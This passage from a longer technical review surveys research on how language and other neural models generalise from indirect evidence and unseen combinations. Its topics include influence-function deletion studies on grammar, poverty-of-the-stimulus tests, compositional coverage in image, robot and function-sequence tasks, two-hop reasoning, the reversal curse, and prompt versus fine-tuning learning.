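$$\frac{1}{1000}\left(\frac{1 \times 2}{4} + \frac{3 \times 1}{1}\right) = 0.0035$$

so removing the sentence should raise the test error by about 0.0035. The models in this study had 67 million weights, which gives *H* more than four quadrillion entries. Dai and colleagues therefore used an approximation, and they also adjusted the scores so that sentences with unusually large *g* would not dominate. The formula is reliable only under conditions that neural networks don't meet. They used it only to rank sentences, and then checked the ranking by retraining.

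The test error came from pairs of sentences that differ in one respect, such as "Carlos said that Lori helped him" and the ungrammatical version with "himself". Counting right and wrong answers would not work here, because the count changes in jumps while an influence function needs a smooth quantity. They used

$$\ell = -\log \sigma(m), \qquad m = \log p(\text{good}) - \log p(\text{bad})$$

where σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. If the model rates both sentences equally, *m* is 0 and the error is 0.69. If *m* is 3, the error is only 0.05, so the pairs on which the model is unsure or wrong count most.

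Dai and colleagues trained five models that differed only in their starting weights. For each pattern, they ranked all the training sentences by influence, set aside the direct evidence with the filters from the earlier study, and deleted the 60,000 most influential sentences that remained, about 2.5% of the corpus. They then retrained the models and tested them on pairs they had not used in the ranking. As a control, they removed 60,000 random sentences of the same length and similar word frequency.

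Removing the influential sentences lowered accuracy more for every pattern in all five models. The extra drop ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. The table gives the accuracy for five of the 15 patterns. Guessing would score 50%.

| Test pair | Random sentences removed | Influential sentences removed |
|---|---|---|
| The dress / dresses crumples | 93.1% | 89.9% |
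| Craig explored that grocery store / stores | 94.2% | 85.6% |
| Carlos said that Lori helped him / himself | 77.9% | 61.7% |
| Only / Even Bill would ever complain | 83.9% | 42.0% |
| It's herself who Karen criticized / criticized Karen | 50.7% | 6.3% |

The largest losses may not show that the models lost knowledge of a pattern. A model that knows nothing about a pattern should score about 50%, while one that scores 6.3% nearly always prefers the wrong sentence. Deleting the sentences that push a model hardest towards the right answer leaves those that push it towards the wrong one, so a very low score may show a preference for the wrong wording. The losses were generally largest for patterns the models had barely learned in the first place. Dai and colleagues accept that, for those patterns, the deletion may only have shifted preferences about the test's sentence templates.

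The influential sentences resembled the test pairs more in structure than in vocabulary. On a standard measure of word overlap, they were only 1.15 to 1.33 times as similar to the test pairs as the random sentences were. Removing the 60,000 sentences with the greatest word overlap also did much less damage than removing the influential ones. To measure structure, the team split each filter into conditions, such as "the subject contains a relative clause", and counted how many a sentence met. For the 11 patterns where this count could vary, the influential sentences met 1.3 to 62 times as many conditions as the random ones, with a median of 4.7. For example, "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves" was influential for a pattern in which "themselves" must match a subject that contains a relative clause. The sentence has no relative clause, but "themselves" must still match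 the right noun.

Related patterns also shared more of their influential sentences, 11.7% on average compared with 5.8% for unrelated patterns. Removing the influential sentences for one pattern usually had almost no effect on the others, so the method had not simply found sentences that help with all grammar.

Unlike Misra and Mahowald, Dai and colleagues left the direct evidence in the corpus when they retrained models. Their experiment therefore shows that models rely on indirect evidence even when they have direct examples, but it doesn't test whether indirect evidence would be enough by itself.

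### Where indirect evidence falls short

Oba and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?*, added sentences to the training text instead of deleting them, and got a negative result. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) reports that the added sentences contained invented words, and that models learned from direct examples such as "*w* loves herself", where *w* is an invented word, but not from indirect ones such as "*w* helping the child loves herself". This is compatible with the result for "a beautiful five days", because that phrase consists of ordinary words and has tens of thousands of related examples in the corpus, while an invented word appears only in the few sentences that the experimenter adds.

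Wilson, Petty and Frank (2023), in *How Abstract Is Linguistic Generalization in Large Language Models?*, found a similar limit in pretrained models. A model that learned a new noun as the object of an active verb could use it as the subject of the passive if it had seen both forms of that verb in pretraining. When it lacked those examples and had to apply the general relation between active and passive, it failed and tended to rely on word order instead.

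Linguists argued about indirect evidence long before language models existed. The "poverty of the stimulus" argument, associated with Noam Chomsky, holds that children hear too few decisive examples to learn certain rules from speech alone, so they must be born with some knowledge of grammar. For example, the question "Will the man who did read the book leave?" comes from "The man who did read the book will leave" by moving the main verb's auxiliary, "will", to the front. A child who had heard only simple questions could instead conclude that the first auxiliary moves, which would put "did" at the front. Simple questions fit both rules, just as 9 and 11.7 both fitted the first table.

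Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, tested four classic cases of this kind. They trained transformers on two versions of text resembling what a young child hears and reads, one without the decisive examples and one with them at their natural rate (about 0.2% of sentences for questions). The tests again used pairs of sentences, so guessing would score 50%.

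| | 10 million words, deleted | 10 million words, kept | 50 million words, deleted | 50 million words, kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Questions** | 55.7% | 55.0% | 53.8% | 54.1% |
| **Reflexives ("herself")** | 52.8% | 53.4% | 65.1% | 62.1% |
| **Limits on question words** | 68.2% | 67.9% | 72.2% | 76.2% |
| **"Want to" and "wanna"** | 77.7% | 64.9% | 84.9% | 75.2% |

All the scores without decisive examples were above chance by more than luck would explain, and Yang and colleagues conclude that transformers can learn these rules in part from indirect evidence. For questions, the transformers' small margin over chance doesn't show that they learned the rule, because a simple model that looks at sequences of five words did better on the same test, scoring between 57 and 61%. The evidence for reflexives is stronger, because the five-word model scored below chance on them and the transformers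 improved with more text.

Children do much better with a similar amount of language. In earlier studies, children aged about four and a half to six formed such questions correctly 80% of the time, and six-year-olds were right about reflexives 89% of the time. The children did different tasks, so their scores can't be compared exactly with the models'.

The models may have lacked a helpful inductive bias. Yang and colleagues tried to provide one in several ways, including training the models on an artificial language of nested brackets, giving them information about sentence structure during training, and starting them with a short memory that gradually lengthened. Some of these changes improved scores on broad grammar tests. The gains on the four classic cases were small and inconsistent, and different changes helped with different rules.

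Sindlinger and colleagues ran the largest of these deletion experiments, and their results gave the least support to learning from indirect evidence. They trained models on up to 5.6 billion tokens and deleted four patterns from the text. At the largest size, accuracy on reflexives fell from 75.0% to 49.9%. On words such as "anymore", which normally need a negation, it fell from 86% to 54%, though that test had only 100 pairs. Accuracy on the order of question words fell from 58.7% to 44.5%. After deletion, the models were not clearly above chance on any of these three patterns. Accuracy stayed high only on sentences such as "There are few cars", where it fell from 98.1% to 91.3%.

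Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of patterns. Sindlinger and colleagues wanted to check whether influence functions find the right sentences, so they picked patterns likely to depend on specific examples. The amount deleted also matters. One filter that Dai and colleagues took from the earlier study removes a sentence only if it has both a reflexive and a relative clause inside the subject, which applies to about 0.01% of the corpus. Sentences like "The boy hurt himself" stay in. Sindlinger and colleagues treat that sentence as an example of the pattern itself, and their example of indirect support is "The boy hurt his knee", which has no reflexive. In terms of the earlier tables, the narrow filter empties one cell and the broader one empties most of a row, which is much harder for a model to work out from related examples.

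### Could leaky filters explain the positive results?

The filter for "a beautiful five days" missed one example in 18 in its last check. If that rate held for the whole corpus, about 140 examples would have remained. The 300 scrambled phrases that Misra and Mahowald added as a safeguard don't fully rule out an effect from the leftover examples. English has no related constructions to support the scrambled order, so the same number of leftover examples of the real order might have had more effect.

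The experiments on related phrases give a better reason to doubt that the result comes from examples of the construction that the deletion missed. Removing plural amounts with singular verbs, together with phrases such as "a few days", lowered the probability the model assigned to the unseen construction, even though most of the missed examples should still have been in the corpus. This argument doesn't apply to the experiment that balanced adjectives and numerals, because it removed about 93% of the cases in which an adjective follows "a", probably including most of the missed examples.

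Leaks are a more serious concern in the work of Dai and colleagues, who did not check a sample of their indirect evidence by hand. For some patterns, the filters removed a construction only when it contained words from the test. "Those products" therefore counted as indirect evidence for agreement between "those" and a plural noun, although it is an ordinary example of that agreement. Such cases show that a model can generalise to an unseen combination by applying a familiar construction to other words, but not that it can learn a construction it has never seen. However, most of the filters did not depend on a list of nouns or verbs in this way, and the earlier team had designed them to delete too much rather than too little.

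In the study of children's language, leaks are unlikely to explain the scores. For reflexives and questions, putting the decisive examples back at their natural rate made little difference, so a few missed examples would have mattered even less. Sindlinger and colleagues, however, suspect a leak in their own data. They think it may be one reason their models still did so well on "There are few cars", along with the pattern being easy to learn.

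Sindlinger and colleagues also ask whether models in such experiments rely on familiar word sequences instead of grammar. The five-word model's results suggest that they might for questions. This is unlikely for "a beautiful five days", since models limited to short sequences got every item wrong. Leaks and word sequences may therefore explain some of the weaker results, but the results for "a beautiful five days" are still good evidence that a model can learn a pattern from related patterns.

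### From small models to large ones

All these models are tiny by current standards, because the method requires many training runs. Dai and colleagues trained 275 models of 67 million weights each, which took about 5,700 hours on powerful graphics processors.

If a small, ordinary transformer learns the pattern, the corpus contained enough indirect evidence for it, and a larger transformer trained on the same text would probably learn it too. Dai and colleagues cite research in which training data affected small and large models in similar ways. They also cite a study in which the most influential examples for larger models shared fewer words with the test, which suggests that larger models may learn from less closely related examples. Researchers have applied influence functions to models with billions of weights, including in studies of reasoning, but at that size they can't check the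 resulting rankings of training examples by retraining from scratch.

Negative results are harder to generalize to models trained on more text. Transformers trained on 100 million words scored 52% on the question test, while GPT-2, trained on 40 gigabytes of text, scored 79%. GPT-5.4 scored above 90% on every part of the benchmark. These models may have become better at using indirect evidence, or they may have read enough decisive examples. We can't tell which from their scores, because nobody deleted those examples before training.

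## How much variety must the training data have before unseen combinations come out right?

*Generalization without Systematicity*, published by Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni in 2018, made unseen combinations a standard test for neural networks. Its data set, SCAN, pairs simple commands with actions, so "walk twice" becomes WALK WALK. When Lake and Baroni held back a random sample of commands, their networks got almost all of them right. In a harder test, the training set contained "jump" only by itself, along with many longer commands that used other verbs, such as "walk twice". The networks then failed on nearly every longer command with "jump", including "jump twice".

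In 2023 Lake and Baroni showed in *Nature* that an ordinary transformer can learn to make this inference. They trained it on many small composition tasks instead of one large set of commands. The words changed meaning from task to task, so memorising them didn't help. In each task, the network had to work out what the words meant from a few examples and then combine them. After training, it made almost no errors on the "jump" commands, but it still failed when the answer had to be longer than any in training.

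Researchers have since measured how much variety networks need when they learn from one fixed training set.

### More examples or more combinations?

Even huge data sets leave most combinations out. Uselis and colleagues checked which adjectives and nouns occur together in LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million captioned pictures, and found that most of the possible pairs never appeared. Even plausible pairs such as "tiny seat" and "melted apple" were rare or absent.

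Researchers studied the effect of missing combinations by building picture sets in which they could choose which combinations to leave out. Each picture has two labelled factors, such as colour and shape, with *n* possible values each. The training set includes *k* combinations for every value, so it covers *nk* of the *n*² possible combinations. With four colours, four shapes and *k* = 2, each colour appears with two shapes and each shape with two colours, and the other eight combinations are used for testing. Unlabelled features such as position vary freely, so the researchers can add pictures without adding combinations.

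The drop of around 78% in recognising coloured digits, mentioned earlier, came from a set with *n* = 3 and *k* = 2. For sets of this size, Uselis and colleagues report accuracy drops of 27 to 95% on unseen combinations. In every picture set, however, accuracy on at least one factor fell by only 3 to 17%. This would happen if a network relied on the factor that is easier to see, such as colour, to guess the other.

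Next they increased the number of pictures up to fourfold. Accuracy on unseen combinations was still 60 to 80% lower than on familiar ones. This experiment used only one combination per value, an extreme case. If every red object is a square, every blue one a circle and every green one a triangle, a network that labels all squares "red" makes no training errors, and more pictures of red squares can't correct it. The result shows that more pictures can't make up for missing combinations, though they may still help once the training data includes more combinations.

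Adding combinations did help, and the networks' internal vectors changed along with their accuracy:

| Share of combinations in training | Internal vectors | Accuracy on unseen combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10% | Don't reliably separate the factor values | About chance |
| 25 to 75% | Contain both factors, but are only partly additive | 60 to 80% |
| 75 to 100% | Close to additive | Above 90% for most picture sets |

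In the last row, the sum of a colour vector and a shape vector accounts for more than 80% of the variation in the internal vectors.

### When two combinations per value are enough

The proof mentioned earlier, that two combinations per value can be enough, relies on two conditions, so the table need not contradict it. The network's vectors must be exactly additive, and the *n* colour vectors and *n* shape vectors must together span 2*n* − 1 dimensions (contain that many independent directions). If both conditions hold, then with ten colours and ten shapes, 20 combinations are enough to train a linear classifier (one that decides by comparing weighted sums) that gets the other 80 right.

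A network can't meet the second condition when a factor has too many values. For example, a network that describes each picture with 100 numbers has at most 100 independent directions, so it can't meet the condition if each factor has more than 50 values.

The first condition requires the network's vectors to be additive already, even for pictures of unseen combinations. The proof therefore gives only the number of labelled combinations that a classifier on top of such a network needs. In the experiments, the network itself had to be trained on more than three quarters of the combinations before its vectors became additive.

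Pretraining reduces the need for varied training data but doesn't remove it. When Uselis and colleagues trained classifiers on vectors produced by pretrained image models, all of them did better on unseen combinations than a network trained from scratch, and all kept improving as the team added combinations to the training data.

### Combinations in image generation

Image-generating models show a similar pattern. In *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained diffusion models on simple drawings. These models turn random noise into a picture step by step. The model receives the desired values, such as a shape and a colour, and a program measures whether the picture has them.

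Four shapes and eight colours gave 32 combinations. The team fixed the total number of training pictures at 5,000, 10,000 or 15,000 and varied how many combinations the pictures covered. At each total, training on more combinations led to higher accuracy on the unseen ones, even though each combination then had fewer pictures. Adding pictures of the same combinations did not consistently improve accuracy.

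A second series kept the number of pictures at about 15,000 and varied the number of shapes and colours. The table lists six of its twelve settings and also gives, for comparison, the smallest number of linked combinations that would determine an additive table of the same size (shapes plus colours minus one).

| Shapes | Colours | Combinations in training | Average colours per shape | Minimum for an additive table | Unseen combinations right |
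|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 8 | 2 | 11 | 38% |
| 8 | 8 | 16 | 2 | 15 | 42% |
| 4 | 16 | 16 | 4 | 19 | 59% |
| 4 | 8 | 16 | 4 | 11 | 90% |
| 8 | 8 | 32 | 4 | 15 | 100% |
| 8 | 16 | 32 | 4 | 23 | 100% |

In the other six settings, each shape appeared with at least six colours on average, and accuracy was always 100%. Sethi and colleagues therefore emphasise the number of colours per shape. The minimum number of combinations for an additive table fits the results about as well, since the three worst scores come from training sets that fall short of it or exceed it by a single combination. Twelve settings, some with only one training run, are too few to choose between these explanations.

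Another of their experiments also suggests that the number of combinations matters, rather than the number of pictures. With the same four shapes and eight colours, models trained on 11 combinations and only about 3,400 pictures scored above 93% on both shape and colour for unseen combinations. Models trained on eight combinations and 15,000 pictures had scored 38%.

Some pairs of factors stayed difficult because the factors interact. For example, the number that sets an object's size corresponds to a different area for a triangle than for a circle. With 75% of the size and shape combinations in training, the models drew the right size for only 72% of the unseen ones, and two thirds of the errors were triangles of one size, drawn about 8% too large. Shape and number of objects were the only pair for which neither factor improved as training covered more combinations. At 75% coverage, the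 shape was right in 10% of the pictures. In most of the pictures, objects touched and merged into a blob that the measuring program could not match to any shape, so the measurement may account for part of this failure.

High coverage of combinations also didn't make the models reliable outside the trained range of values. One model, trained on 75% of the combinations of size, position, shape and colour, got every factor right on the rest. When the requested position lay outside the trained range, the model never put the object in the right place. It always got the colour right, but it drew the right shape only 32% of the time, although every shape had appeared in the training data.

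### Covering every pair

With more than two factors, the number of combinations quickly becomes too large to cover. Software testers have the same problem, and they often test every pair of settings instead of every full combination.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Compositional Generalization in Sequential Robot Tasks*, tried this with a simulated robot arm. Each instruction names one of four objects, one of four containers and one of four buttons. The robot has to put the object into the container and then press the button, so there are 64 possible tasks. They contain 48 different pairs: 16 of object and container, 16 of object and button, and 16 of container and button. Since each task includes three pairs, 16 tasks can cover every pair exactly once. One way to choose them is to number the values from 0 to 3 and set the button *b* for each object *o* and container *c* by

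$$b = (o + c) \bmod 4$$

where "mod 4" means the remainder after division by 4. Object 2 and container 3, for example, go with button 1.

A network trained on 16 tasks that covered every pair succeeded in 78.2% of its attempts at the other 48, while one trained on all 64 tasks succeeded in 78.6% of its attempts overall. Both had the same total number of demonstrations, so the second network had a quarter as many per task. When demonstrations were scarce, training on the 16 tasks gave better results than training on all 64, but the difference narrowed as the total grew.

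Networks trained on fewer tasks did much worse on unseen ones. In one series, networks trained on 4, 8 and 16 tasks succeeded on unseen tasks 0.8%, 24% and 82% of the time. Their error on familiar tasks was nearly identical, so measuring it would not have revealed the failures. Among training sets of equal size, networks generally succeeded more often on an unseen task when more of its three pairs had occurred in training.

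Four tasks are enough to include each object, container and button once. A network trained on such a set did those four tasks well but succeeded on only 0.4% of attempts at the others. Wang and colleagues then fine-tuned it with one demonstration of each of the 64 tasks, which raised this figure to 54.7%. The other tasks were then no longer unseen, but a network trained from scratch on the same amount of data did far worse. The first network had therefore probably already learned the movements and only needed to learn which ones matched the new instructions.

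Pairs were enough here because the three parts of the task are independent. In another task, the robot had to put one object into any container except a named one, and then put a second object into the named one. The right first movement therefore depends on which container is named. Wang and colleagues kept the number of training tasks at 12 and varied how many of the 12 pairs of first object and named container these tasks covered. With fewer pairs, the robot succeeded less often on unseen tasks and more often put the first object into the container reserved for the second.

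Another network received only the part of the instruction that applied to the current step. When the steps were independent, it did well on unseen combinations even with few training tasks. In the task with two containers, training on more combinations could not teach it to keep the named container free, because it had no information about that container during the first step.

### The order of the parts

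When a task consists of several operations in a row, the positions where each operation has appeared in the training sequences also matter. In *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to apply sequences of functions to strings of letters, such as sorting the letters, keeping only the vowels and finding the most frequent letter. They then tested the models on new sequences of the same functions.

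To measure how far the test departed from training, the team compared how often each function *i* occurs at a given position, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$D = \sum_i p_{\text{test}}(i)\,\log\frac{p_{\text{test}}(i)}{p_{\text{train}}(i)}$$

If the frequencies are the same in training and test, *D* is 0. Suppose there are only two functions, and one of them comes first in 90% of the training sequences but in 10% of the test sequences. Then *D* is about 1.76. If a function comes first in the test but never in training, *D* is infinite. Accuracy fell steadily as this divergence grew, even for models that had learned to write out the result of each step. Those models otherwise handled new sequences of familiar length almost perfectly.

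Other models learned only from inputs and final results. On unseen sequences, they scored between 70 and 100% in some settings and 0% in others. Pruthi and colleagues traced the difference to sequences that look different but do the same thing. For example, if the most frequent letter in a string is a vowel, removing the consonants and then finding the most frequent letter gives the same result as doing those steps in reverse order. A model trained on one of these sequences has in effect seen the other. Accuracy was 70% when every test sequence had an equivalent in the training set, and 4% when no test sequence matched a training sequence on even 1% of the inputs.

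The scores of 0% came from functions that replace each letter according to a random one-to-one table. The models failed even on sequences of just two such functions, although the training data can determine the answer. Write *f* for the first function and *g* for the second. Because one-to-one replacements can be undone, an unseen sequence follows from three seen ones:

$$g_B f_Y = (g_B f_X)\,(g_A f_X)^{-1}\,(g_A f_Y)$$

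The same rule fills in the missing block in matrix completion. The training sets contained about 80% of the possible sequences, which leaves plenty of such triples, but the networks didn't find this solution, so sufficient coverage doesn't guarantee that a network will find it. Writing out the intermediate results made the problem much easier because each step then required only one familiar function.

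Equivalent sequences can inflate scores for larger models too. Pruthi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, a language model with 8 billion weights, to predict the output of programs from the coding test LiveCodeBench. Accuracy rose substantially when the fine-tuning set contained other programs that did the same job as the test programs, and very little when it did not. Replacing the programs' names with random strings did not change this, so the model wasn't just matching names to answers. But real programs differ in many ways at once, and Pruthi and colleagues don't claim equivalence explains the whole gain.

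### Skills and scale

In language, the parts of a combination can be whole skills. Zhao, Kaur and colleagues (2024), in *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?*, fine-tuned models with 7 and 13 billion weights on short texts written by GPT-4. Each text combined up to three skills from areas such as rhetoric, literature and reasoning. The models then got better at writing texts that combined four or five skills, and at combining skills from categories missing from the fine-tuning texts. Pretraining must have included many examples of those skills, so the fine-tuning probably taught the models how to combine skills on request, much as Lake and Baroni's small tasks did with words.

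Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, found that larger networks and more data are enough for success on unseen combinations, as long as the training distribution covers enough of the possible tasks. The picture experiment by Uselis and colleagues doesn't contradict this, because its extra pictures only repeated familiar combinations.

Redhardt and colleagues report that when networks succeed, a linear classifier can read the parts of a task from their internal numbers. They also report that the classifier's accuracy correlates with the failures of image generators to combine known concepts. High accuracy doesn't guarantee success, though, because in the picture experiments a linear classifier trained on all the combinations could read both factors perfectly from networks that still got 20 to 40% of unseen combinations wrong.

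### How much exposure does reinforcement learning need?

After pretraining a model, developers often use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training makes the kinds of attempt that succeed more likely. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025) tested how much a model must have seen of a new context before reinforcement learning can extend a skill to it.

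Researchers trained models with 100 million weights from scratch on computer-generated arithmetic problems. The same calculation could appear as a story about animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. In pretraining, one context had problems of 2 to 20 steps, while a second context had only two-step problems, and the researchers varied how many problems the second context had. Reinforcement learning then used 200,000 problems of 2 to 20 steps, half from each context.

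When the second context made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data, reinforcement learning failed to extend the longer calculations to it. With 1%, results in that context improved greatly, even on 20-step problems. A problem counted as solved if at least one of 128 attempts got both the answer and every step right. Reinforcement learning probably failed at 0% and 0.1% because it had almost no successful attempts to build on.

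The threshold of between 0.1 and 1% applies to this experiment and may be quite different for large models. These small models were trained only on generated problems, so with no exposure to the second context, even its words were missing from their training data. Ordinary pretraining text would cover both zoos and schools. However, 1% is a lot of text, about 100 million of the 10 billion pretraining tokens if the share is measured in tokens.

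Zhang and colleagues also tested longer calculations without a change of context. After pretraining on problems of up to 10 steps, reinforcement learning on problems of 11 to 14 steps improved results on those problems and on problems of 15 to 20 steps. Before reinforcement learning, the models could solve some of the 11- to 14-step problems if they had many attempts. On problems of up to 10 steps, reinforcement learning made the first attempt more reliable but didn't increase the number of problems the models could solve in 128 attempts.

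### What the training data must contain

Most of these networks are small and learned from artificial data, which is how the experimenters could know exactly which combinations were missing. A later section covers how the strongest models do on ARC-AGI and other tasks built to be new. For the networks tested here, success on unseen combinations depended on several conditions:

- Training has to include every factor value that the test uses. When a requested position lay outside the trained range, the image generator of Sethi and colleagues never placed the object correctly.
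- Each value should occur with several others. An average of six colours per shape was always enough in the image generators. The classifiers of Uselis and colleagues needed more than 75% of all combinations to get above 90% on most picture sets.
- Two combinations per value are enough for a linear classifier if the network's vectors are exactly additive and the vectors for the two factors together span 2*n* − 1 dimensions, as Uselis and colleagues proved.
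- If three factors are independent, it can be enough to cover every pair. The robot of Wang and colleagues needed 16 of 64 tasks.
- If the right action depends on two factors together, training has to cover the combinations of those two. The robot made more errors with the two containers when some of these pairs were missing.
- Each operation should occur at the positions where the test will use it. Accuracy in the experiments of Pruthi and colleagues fell as these positions changed, even for models that wrote out every step.
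- Reinforcement learning needs a base to build on. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, simple problems from the new context had to make up more than 0.1% of pretraining, and 1% was enough.
- Practice in combining helps even with parts that were not in the practice material, as Zhao, Kaur and colleagues found for language skills.

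## Does it matter whether the related examples are in the training data or in the prompt?

Models often combine facts more reliably when the facts are in the prompt than when the models learned them in training. Researchers have tested this by giving models invented facts, both in prompts and in training data.

### Two facts that a model fails to join

Suppose a prompt contains the statements "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in the city of Showing," followed by the question "Where was Russ's spouse born?" A transformer processes text in a series of layers, and in each layer it can pass information from one word to another. Because "Hay" occurs in both statements, the transformer can connect "Russ" to "Hay" and then "Hay" to "Showing."

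Now suppose the model learned the two facts from separate training documents, and the prompt contains only the question, which doesn't include the word "Hay". Early layers would have to produce an internal vector for Hay, and later layers would have to use it to look up Hay's birthplace. Training on the separate documents doesn't teach the network to do this. It learns to output "Hay" after text about Russ, and "Showing" after text that contains "Hay". A vector that makes the network output "Hay" may not work for looking up facts about Hay. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024), the source of this example, offers this explanation as a hypothesis.

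Researchers fine-tuned four models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B, on 693 pairs of facts that could be joined to answer a two-step question, with 30 phrasings of each fact's question and answer. For 450 pairs, the training data also included the two-step question and its answer, so that the models could learn how to join facts. The researchers tested the models on the other 243 two-step questions. The models recalled the single facts almost perfectly, and they answered the new two-step questions well if they first wrote out their reasoning. Writing "Russ is married to Hay", for example, puts the name that links the two facts into the text. When the models had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance.

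The failure probably isn't just due to the network storing the first fact in a later layer than the second. If that were the only problem, about half the pairs would be in the right order by chance, and accuracy would be around 50%. Balesni and colleagues also forced Llama 3 to store the facts in the right order, which didn't help.

Llama 3 did answer some two-step questions without writing out any reasoning when both facts were in the same training document, or when both were in the prompt among ten unrelated couples. The success with shared documents may come from a shortcut, because a document that contains both facts teaches the model directly that "Showing" tends to follow "Russ".

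### Facts need practice as a second step

Llama 3 also did better when only one of the two facts was new. For example, Balesni and colleagues trained it on fictional people's favourite programming languages, then asked who had created a given person's favourite language. It got about 20% of such questions right without written reasoning. It gave the real-world fact correctly only about 65% of the time, so it could hardly have scored much above 65%.

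Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, suggest why a real fact might be easier to use. They trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on invented facts. Every fact appeared by itself in training, and some also appeared in two-step questions. The network eventually answered new two-step questions perfectly if both facts had appeared in other two-step questions. Late in training, it also improved on questions whose first fact had appeared only by itself, but it never learned to use a second fact that had appeared only by itself.

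By the fifth layer, the network had usually computed the intermediate answer (Hay, in the earlier example). For a question about a single fact, this was already the final answer, and the upper layers only had to pass it on. Only two-step questions trained those layers to look up a second fact. Zhang and colleagues then built a network that runs its layers twice, feeding the result of the first pass into the second. It can use the same layers for both lookups, and it generalised to all the types of question they tested.

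A real fact, such as who created a programming language, probably appears in many contexts in pretraining, including some that mention the language only indirectly. This would explain the 20%. It also fits the finding of Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues that an operation should occur in training at the position where the test uses it.

Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, found a similar limit in ordinary English. They trained small models on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a friend and an enemy. The models scored 97% on single facts but about 1% on questions that required combining two, such as when a person's friend was born. The researchers then added combined facts about some of the people to the pretraining text. They tried nine formats for the added text. Accuracy on two-step questions about those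 people rose to as much as 76%, but it stayed at 1 to 2% for everyone else in every format. The 76% may partly reflect recall, since the added text may have stated some of the answers. Karmim and colleagues conclude that the models learned associations about particular people instead of a reusable way to join facts.

### The reversal failure

A model can also fail to use a single fact when a question reverses its order. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts, such as that the composer of "Abyssal Melodies" is Uriah Hawthorne. When training gave the description before the name, the model was right 96.7% of the time if asked for the name, but only 0.1% of the time if given the name and asked for the description. When training gave the name first, accuracy was 50% for questions in the same order and 0% for reversed ones. Using larger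 models, adding more paraphrases and including examples of other facts in both orders made no difference. However, models could reverse a fact when it was in the prompt.

The same study found signs of the problem in GPT-4's answers about real celebrities. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parent, it could name the celebrity only 33% of the time. This is weaker evidence, because the researchers didn't know how often each name came first in GPT-4's training text.

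A language model learns to predict later words from earlier ones, so a sentence that ends in "Uriah Hawthorne" gives it no practice in starting from that name. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) supports this explanation. Its models could handle inverse relations, and training on both orders largely removed the failure. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) used a similar remedy in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, training on each text both forwards and backwards while keeping names intact. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) made a different change to the fine-tuning data in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, which raised the success rate of a model with a billion weights on reversals from near zero to 50%.

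A model can score better on reversed questions without having learned one fact it can use in both directions. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) examined models trained to fill in words hidden anywhere in a sentence. These models could answer reversed questions, but they seemed to store each direction as a separate entry. They also needed training that included predicting the name the reversed question asks for.

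### The same facts in the prompt and in fine-tuning

In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) directly compared the two ways of learning. They either fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash on a set of invented facts or put the set in its prompt. For the largest sets, the prompt held only a random eighth of the documents because long prompts made the model's answers worse.

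The experiments used the invented celebrities from the reversal study and three new sets of facts. One had a hundred comparisons, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", which the model had to reverse. Another had 69 pairs of premises for simple deductions, such as "if all glon are yomp and all troff are glon, then all troff are yomp". The largest covered 110 real categories of animals and objects and their properties, with the words replaced by nonsense. Its 2,200 short documents contained the equivalents of statements such as "dogs are mammals" and "mammals are warm-blooded", and the model was tested on whether dogs are warm-blooded. Wrong answers used properties that were true of something else, so a model couldn't rule them out just because they looked unfamiliar.

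| Test | After fine-tuning | With the facts in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Reversing facts about invented celebrities | Near zero | Nearly perfect |
| Reversing nonsense comparisons | Weaker | Better, but by a smaller margin |
| Simple deductions | Somewhat above chance | Much better |
| Reversals within the large set of categories | Above chance | Better |
| Inferences about a category with only one known fact | Poor | Hardly any better |

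The near-zero score makes the failure look worse than it was. Each celebrity question offered four names, so random guessing would score about 25%. The fine-tuned model scored lower because it always preferred names that had come at the end of training sentences, which were the wrong answers.

The model succeeds on reversals within the large set, which is an exception to the reversal failure. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the model can also reach the answer through other facts. For example, if the training text says that birds include eagles and that eagles have wings, the model can connect eagles with birds through their wings. This is triangulation, although it may rely on association rather than logic.

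But a smaller version of the model did worse on some tests, including deductions, with the facts in its prompt than after fine-tuning on them. Replacing the celebrities' names with nonsense also lowered the larger model's score considerably when the facts were in the prompt, so putting facts in the prompt may work less well with unfamiliar material. Lampinen and colleagues tested only this family of models, which is now old.

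They then used the model's ability to reason from a prompt to improve its fine-tuning data. In one version, the model rewrote each sentence and stated what followed from it. For example, it might infer "zax are shorter than trillips" from "trillips are taller than zax". In another, the model received all the training documents at once and wrote down what followed from combining one of them with the others. Fine-tuning on the original facts plus these inferences was almost as accurate on the celebrity reversals as putting the facts in the prompt. On the large set of categories, fine-tuning this way was often more accurate than using the prompt, although inferences about categories with only one known fact remained difficult.

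The added sentences contain only information that the original facts already implied. They state it directly, so the model no longer has to infer it when someone asks the question.

### When models do join scattered hints

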